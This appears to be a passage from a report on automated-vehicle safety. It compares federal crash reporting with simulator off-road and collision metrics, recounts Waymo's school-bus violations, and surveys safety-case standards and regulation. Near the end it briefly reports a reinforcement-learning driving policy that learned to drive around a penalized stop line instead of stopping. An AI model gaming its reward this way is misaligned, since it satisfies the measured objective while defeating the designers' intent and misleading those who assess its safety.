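Crashes that only damage property go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated car struck something. Driver-assistance systems, which need a human to supervise them, have lighter rules. The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. It also covers crashes in which the automated car allegedly contributed to someone else's impact without touching anything itself.

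These definitions don't match what simulators count:

| Event | In a typical simulator | In federal reports |
|---|---|---|
| Another car scrapes the stationary robotaxi, $500 damage | collision, but not at fault | no |
| The robotaxi scrapes a parked car, $500 damage | at-fault collision | yes |
| A wheel touches the kerb, no damage | off-road event | no |
| A wheel hits the kerb and bends | off-road event | yes |
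| The robotaxi brakes abruptly and two cars behind it collide, $5,000 damage | usually nothing | yes, if it allegedly contributed |
| The robotaxi misses a pedestrian by a fifth of a second | nothing | no |
| The robotaxi passes a stopped school bus | nothing | no |

Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records exclude such vehicles too. This keeps the comparison fair, but neither rate includes the harm a driver causes when nothing touches their car.

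Several groups asked NHTSA to collect more data, including mileage and near misses. The agency declined, saying the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. It can request mileage during an investigation. It also declined to require independent checks of the reports because it already compares them with police records, complaints and news coverage. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will give the groups another chance to argue for mileage.

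### What an off-road event corresponds to

Most simulated off-road events would not appear in these records. The closest category is the single-vehicle crash, which includes hitting a fixed object and running off the road. Driverless cars have fewer of these crashes than human drivers do. Over its 271 million miles, Waymo had two single-vehicle crashes with an injury, where human drivers would have had 72. It had none with an airbag deployment, compared with 54 expected, which by the rule of three means at least 94% fewer. The IIHS study found 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes of all reportable kinds. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The driverless share was between a fifth and just over half of the human share, depending on the definitions.

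The human figure of 72 single-vehicle injury crashes in 271 million miles works out to one every 6 million km. In Waymax, the replayed human drivers were off-road in 0.32% of eight-second runs, which is once every 42 minutes, or every 28 km at 40 km/h. By the simulator's count, ordinary drivers therefore leave the road about 200,000 times as often as they have a single-vehicle injury crash. Map errors can account for some of the gap, and a tyre can also brush a kerb without causing harm.

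The definitions also differ in other ways. The US Federal Highway Administration counts a crash as a roadway departure if the vehicle first crossed an edge line or centre line, or otherwise left the travelled way. A crash after drifting into oncoming traffic is therefore a roadway departure, but a simulator doesn't count the drift as off-road because the oncoming lane is drivable. If a car mounts the pavement and hits someone, Jang's scheme classifies the crash under pedestrians. Police data may treat a parked car as a fixed object, so hitting one can count as a single-vehicle crash, whereas every simulator discussed here would count it as a collision.

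Converting an off-road rate into a rate of real crashes requires knowing what fraction of departures from the road end in damage or injury. Federal reports can't provide that fraction because they omit departures that cause neither.

### School buses

The clearest recent case of dangerous driving without a crash began in September 2025, when Waymo's cars started passing school buses that had stopped for children. Drivers in the United States must stop and wait for a school bus with flashing red lights. NHTSA described an incident in Atlanta in which a Waymo car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm, while students were getting off.

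Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the program predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the program sometimes treated a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus as if it were blocking the bus, and moved the car on. Waymo knew of 12 citations between late September and mid-November, and of no collisions.

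The fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, so it received roughly one such citation every 1.2 million miles. Waymo's cars are in an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles. The cited violations were at least as common as injury crashes, but they don't affect any of the crash rates above. Those rates also combine every version of the software, so if a new release introduced a fault that caused crashes, it would take a long time to show in them.

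Waymo corrected the software by 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, but the violations continued. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote employee a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The employee wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, five other vehicles passed the same bus, which suggests that human drivers also break this rule. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the filing doesn't give the rate.

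In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after the fix. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) notes that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. Both statements can be true. The January incident shows that a human mistake can produce the same violation as a software fault.

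A separate investigation concerns a collision on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, according to the company's report to NHTSA (2026). Injury statistics include this collision, even if it turns out that no driver could have avoided it, but they don't include cases where a car drives past a bus while a student is crossing, as happened in Austin.

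### The part played by reinforcement learning

Waymo's crash record is not evidence for reinforcement learning in particular. On its safety page, the company presents the results as those of the whole system and doesn't mention how it trained any part of it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) opens with the importance of using several kinds of sensors rather than cameras alone. According to the recall filing, one component predicts what other road users intend and special features deal with priority vehicles, but the filing doesn't state whether either was trained with reinforcement learning. Remote employees also help in unusual situations. Any of these could account for much of the low crash rate.

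## Off-road and collision rates in safety cases and regulation

Cars have no crash records until they are on the road, so someone has to decide without those records whether to let the cars drive. Under most of the newer rules, that decision depends on a *safety case*. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment.

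A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can turn out to be false. Evidence includes test results, designs and records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, often by dividing the claim into smaller ones. UL Standards & Engagement gives an example from Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. The claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians may depend on the claims that it manoeuvres around detected pedestrians and that it stops if it can't. Both apply only to detected pedestrians, so the case also needs a claim that the vehicle detects pedestrians.

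### A claim that the car stays on the road

Suppose a developer claims that a car stays on the road in a named district, and offers as evidence a million simulated nine-second runs in which the car never left the drivable area. The runs total 2,500 hours of driving. If they are independent, then by the rule of three the off-road rate is below one event in about 830 hours.

This is a result about a simulator. To apply it to the district's streets, the developer needs at least five further claims:

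| Further claim | How it could be false | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated car moves like the real one | Real tyres slide on a wet bend where simulated tyres grip | The same manoeuvres on a track and in simulation |
| The scenes represent the district | Few runs include its tightest roundabout | Scenes sampled from drives there, checked against traffic counts |
| The maps are correct | The council has moved a kerb | A recent survey and a procedure for updates |
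| Perception works | Low sun hides the edge of the road | Errors measured on real sensor data, including in bad conditions |
| The policy is unchanged | The team retrained it after the test | A record that links the test to the version in the car |

HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering company, gives an example of the second problem: a system tested only in Greenwich and Coventry could not be approved for a route in Milton Keynes where it has never driven. The company also recommends listing the equipment that must be free of faults for the system to operate. In the example, that would add a claim about the steering and brakes.

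If an assessor is 90% confident in each of the five claims, and the claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Ten million runs instead of one million would lower the bound to one event in 8,300 hours but leave the 59% unchanged. If any of the claims is false, the simulated rate is no longer good evidence that the car stays on the road, though it may still do so.

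The main claim also needs a definition of leaving the road, since simulators differ on whether a wheel on the kerb counts. The argument is only one branch of a safety case, and other branches have to cover collisions, traffic law and equipment failures.

### Standards for building the case

None of the main standards and regulations sets a maximum off-road or collision rate. They differ in what they require instead:

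| Standard or rule | Basis for judging safety | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, a US standard | Process: a safety case with the developer's own criteria | Can be evidence if the developer justifies the tool |
| ISO 34502, international guidance for highways | Process: evaluation in scenarios | Part of scenario-based evaluation |
| ISO/TS 5083, broader international guidance | Process: the developer defines risk criteria, which can be numerical | Computed collision rates are one example of validation |
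| UN rules of 2026 | Comparison with a competent and careful driver, plus a safety case | Tools must meet credibility criteria |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No unreasonable risk, with an indicative rate for deaths | Results must meet criteria for virtual tools |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Comparison with careful and competent drivers | Accepted alongside track and road tests |
| US federal standards | Physical tests that manufacturers certify themselves | Does not replace the physical tests |

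UL says its UL 4600 standard doesn't define pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk. A developer can use a collision rate as evidence, but has to justify the threshold as well as the measurement. The standard also covers tool qualification, which means showing that a tool such as a simulator is good enough for the job.

UL 4600 also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements used to check whether the case's assumptions hold once cars are in service. In the example above, the developer could count real departures from the road and compare them with the simulated bound of 1.2 per 1,000 hours on average. If the cars left the road five times in 1,000 hours, at least one of the supporting claims would almost certainly be false.

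ISO 34502, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), describes how to evaluate a system in chosen scenarios during development. It applies only to limited-access highways, so it wouldn't cover most streets in the district. *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) has a wider scope and gives guidance for cars that drive themselves without constant supervision in at least some conditions.

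ISO/TS 5083 comes closest to the measurements used in reinforcement-learning research. It includes an example of validation by computing collision rates and another of a numerical criterion for acceptable risk, but neither sets a limit that every car must meet. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) presents the two standards as complementary. It argues that older standards for hardware faults and functional shortcomings are insufficient for highly automated systems, partly because machine learning behaves probabilistically.

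### The United Nations and European rules

In June 2026 the vehicle-standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved two sets of rules for automated driving. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries must still write into their own law. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) lists the United States, China, Japan, the EU and the UK among those that voted for it. The other is UN Regulation 185, which falls under an agreement that lets countries recognize each other's vehicle approvals.

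Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said it was expected to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object.

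Both sets of rules require manufacturers to have a safety management system, submit a safety case and monitor their cars in service. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely on these requirements more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, contrasts the January draft's safety-case approach with a single performance threshold. A low simulated collision rate can therefore support an application, but no fixed rate guarantees approval.

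Simulators have to meet credibility criteria, so a developer must justify the simulator as well as report its results. A simulator could be credible for one purpose but not another. The one used in the J-turn tests, for example, might support a claim about the car's angle but not one about rollovers.

The rules also compare automated driving systems with a competent and careful human driver. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they apply this concept. They could use a model of a reference driver, a list of required behaviours, or both, and neither approach is presumed better.

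The choice of reference driver can decide whether a collision counts as a failure. Suppose a car cuts in 20 metres ahead, travelling 10 metres per second slower, and keeps its speed. A driver who reacts after one second closes 10 metres of the gap before braking. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 10²/(2 × 7), or 7.1 metres, so the driver avoids a crash with 2.9 metres to spare. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 22.1 metres and crashes. If an automated car hits the other vehicle here, the collision counts as a failure only if the reference driver is the one who reacts after one second.

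An earlier UN rule for automated lane-keeping, Regulation 157, contains two reference-driver models. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, question how competent and careful these models are. Any safety case that uses a weak reference driver could accept collisions that a good driver would avoid.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 already requires manufacturers to document that a system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios throughout its life. It also provides criteria for assessing manufacturers' results, particularly those from virtual tools. As adopted in 2022, it gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative target, but lets manufacturers use other measures.

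That target is one death in 10 million hours, so demonstrating it by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. To compare a simulated collision rate with the target, the developer would also need to know how often each kind of collision kills someone.

### Careful and competent drivers in British law

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Under its section *Statement of safety principles* (2024), these principles must aim for safety equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers. In June 2026 the government published a draft for consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), which sets the standard at "equivalent". The British insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expected the final version to go to Parliament in 2027.

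The draft rejects a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, because early deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Human crash rates also vary between types of road, and records from some police forces are unreliable. Crash data also arrive too late, because the government has to decide before the cars are in general use.

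Simulation could provide a collision rate in time, from as many runs as needed. But there is no sound human rate to compare it with, because errors in the recordings inflate the collision rate of replayed human drivers. A rate for careful and competent drivers would be even harder to get, because someone would first have to decide which recorded drivers qualify.

The draft instead has ten principles about behaviour, including obeying traffic law, keeping control of the vehicle, responding to hazards and interacting safely with other road users. British agencies have also adapted driving examiners' framework into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering basing a standard for automated lane-keeping on drivers who would qualify to train as examiners.

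According to the draft, automated vehicles as a group will be as safe as careful and competent drivers if each vehicle behaves as those drivers do. This is plausible for common situations but doubtful for rare ones. A one-hour test drive is very unlikely to reveal a fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours. Examiners can also assume that a person who handles one junction well will handle a similar one, whereas a learned policy may fail because of a detail that no human driver would notice. Many simulated runs could help if the simulator includes the situations in which the policy fails.

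### The federal position in the United States

Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before sale. The federal safety standards consist of tests that an independent party can repeat on a production vehicle. Many of them were written for cars with a driver's seat and a steering wheel. Regulators can act after deployment if a defect creates an unreasonable risk.

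In January 2026 NHTSA requested comments on the draft global regulation in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), including whether it conflicted with American standards and how it might affect innovation. The United States voted for the regulation in June. Countries party to the underlying agreement are expected to begin incorporating a new regulation or explain why they can't.

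A paper that NHTSA (2026) submitted for the UN working group's October meeting lists potential chapters on safety cases, testing methods and continuous monitoring. This suggests that American policy may move closer to the UN approach, but the list doesn't require anything of manufacturers.

### Whether it is enough to be safer than average

Phrases such as "unreasonable risk" leave open how much harm is acceptable. One answer is a *positive risk balance*, under which automated cars must cause no more harm overall than human drivers would. A German government commission adopted this principle in 2017. Kauffmann, Fahrenkrog and colleagues (2022) note in *Positive risk balance* that the European Commission and an ISO report also call for proof of a positive risk balance before launch.

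The case for this criterion is strong because it concerns deaths and injuries directly and doesn't demand a perfect car. If automated cars are safer than the drivers they would replace, delaying them means more people die. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 argument by Kalra and Groves that even a 10% improvement would justify deployment. Crash records show that a large improvement is possible in practice. IIHS, for example, found a 68% reduction for Waymo.

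The average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or half asleep. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes eliminating the deaths these drivers cause as a historic achievement, but asks whether this is the right standard. Waymo also compares its cars with a hypothetical driver who is always attentive and never impaired.

Koopman and Widen consider a positive risk balance necessary but insufficient. One of their objections is that the balance can be positive even when risk shifts from one group to another. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but pedestrians, who may get no benefit from the car, are in more danger. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would, which is evidence against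 such a shift in Waymo's case.

The balance can also make the automated driver look safer because of other equipment in the car. Suppose human drivers in ordinary cars cause 100 deaths over a certain distance. Automatic emergency braking reduces this to 80, and switching on the automated driver raises it to 90. The automated car causes 10% fewer deaths than ordinary cars, but the same car would cause fewer still with a human driving. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*.

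An at-fault collision rate leaves out the crashes that a robotaxi provokes by braking unpredictably, so Koopman and Widen want both the at-fault rate and the total crash rate to be lower than the corresponding human rates. By this standard, a simulated at-fault collision rate such as nuPlan's is not enough on its own, although log replay makes the total rate hard to interpret.

They also argue that a good average safety record doesn't excuse negligence. The law doesn't forgive a driver who runs a red light and kills someone just because they have saved other lives. If a car's designers think a traffic law is too strict, they should try to change it instead of programming the car to break it.

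Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, takes these objections further with a deliberately extreme example. He imagines that American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Koopman argues that the public would rightly reject this.

Koopman instead proposes a separate threshold for each aspect of safety. A car would have to cause no more harm overall than human drivers, avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, drive defensively and obey traffic rules except with good reason. It could not make up for failing one requirement by doing well on another. In reinforcement learning terms, each requirement would be a constraint rather than a penalty, which a high enough reward elsewhere can offset.

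The strongest objection to strict thresholds is that they can lead to more deaths. In Koopman's example, banning the cars until they stop running red lights would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. Koopman acknowledges that the first acceptable cars might save somewhat fewer lives, and expects further improvement later. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the fault takes to fix, and on whether a car that saves so many lives should be kept off the road until then.

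Separate thresholds also require more data. If cyclists are involved in a tenth of injury crashes, showing that they are no worse off takes about ten times as much driving as showing this for all road users together. Even so, the British draft includes a principle against disproportionately increasing the risk to one group. A simulation study could provide some of the relevant evidence by reporting breaches of traffic rules and separate collision figures for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles.

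### Evidence after retraining

All these approaches assume that the evidence applies to the car now on the road, but developers often change its software. Koopman warns that any update can weaken predictions based on earlier driving. Waymo's school-bus violations, for example, began after a new software release.

Updates are a particular problem for learned policies. In a conventional program, engineers can sometimes show that a change affects only one function, and keep the safety evidence for the rest. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour anywhere, including in situations that the new training data didn't cover. For example, Wei and colleagues trained their driver further on failures, which resolved many time-outs but seems to have made it leave the road more often.

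An unchanged rate doesn't show that the driving is unchanged. Suppose the old and new versions of a driver each leave the road in 30 of 10,000 test scenes, a rate of 0.3%. If they fail in entirely different scenes, the new version has fixed 30 failures and introduced 30 others. Running both versions in the same scenes with the same random numbers would reveal this. The developer also needs test scenes that weren't used in retraining.

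ISO/TS 5083 covers change management while cars are in service and has an annex on artificial intelligence. The British government plans to deal with software updates through conditions on a vehicle's authorization. Neither makes old test results valid for a new driving policy. A developer who wants to reuse those results has to argue that the new version is no worse than the old one, and as the mileage calculations showed, even a small doubt about this can require millions of miles of extra driving.

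Learned policies also make it harder to check a claim by reading the software. In a rule-based planner, an assessor can look up the minimum gap to the car ahead and check where the program applies it. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may contain no such number. The assessor can read its reward, but that describes what the designers encouraged rather than what the policy learned. For example, the policy trained in Tartu was penalized for crossing the stop line on red, and learned to drive around the line.

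The British draft leaves explainability out of its ten principles because the government thinks it fits better elsewhere in the framework. An assessor can still judge a learned driving policy by its behaviour, but only in situations that someone thought to test. One alternative is to add a separate, simpler system that brakes when the gap ahead becomes too small. Engineers can inspect that rule directly, though they still have to show that the sensors measure the gap correctly and that braking is safe in the circumstances. Koopman and Widen point out that an emergency stop in the path of oncoming traffic can make a crash more likely.
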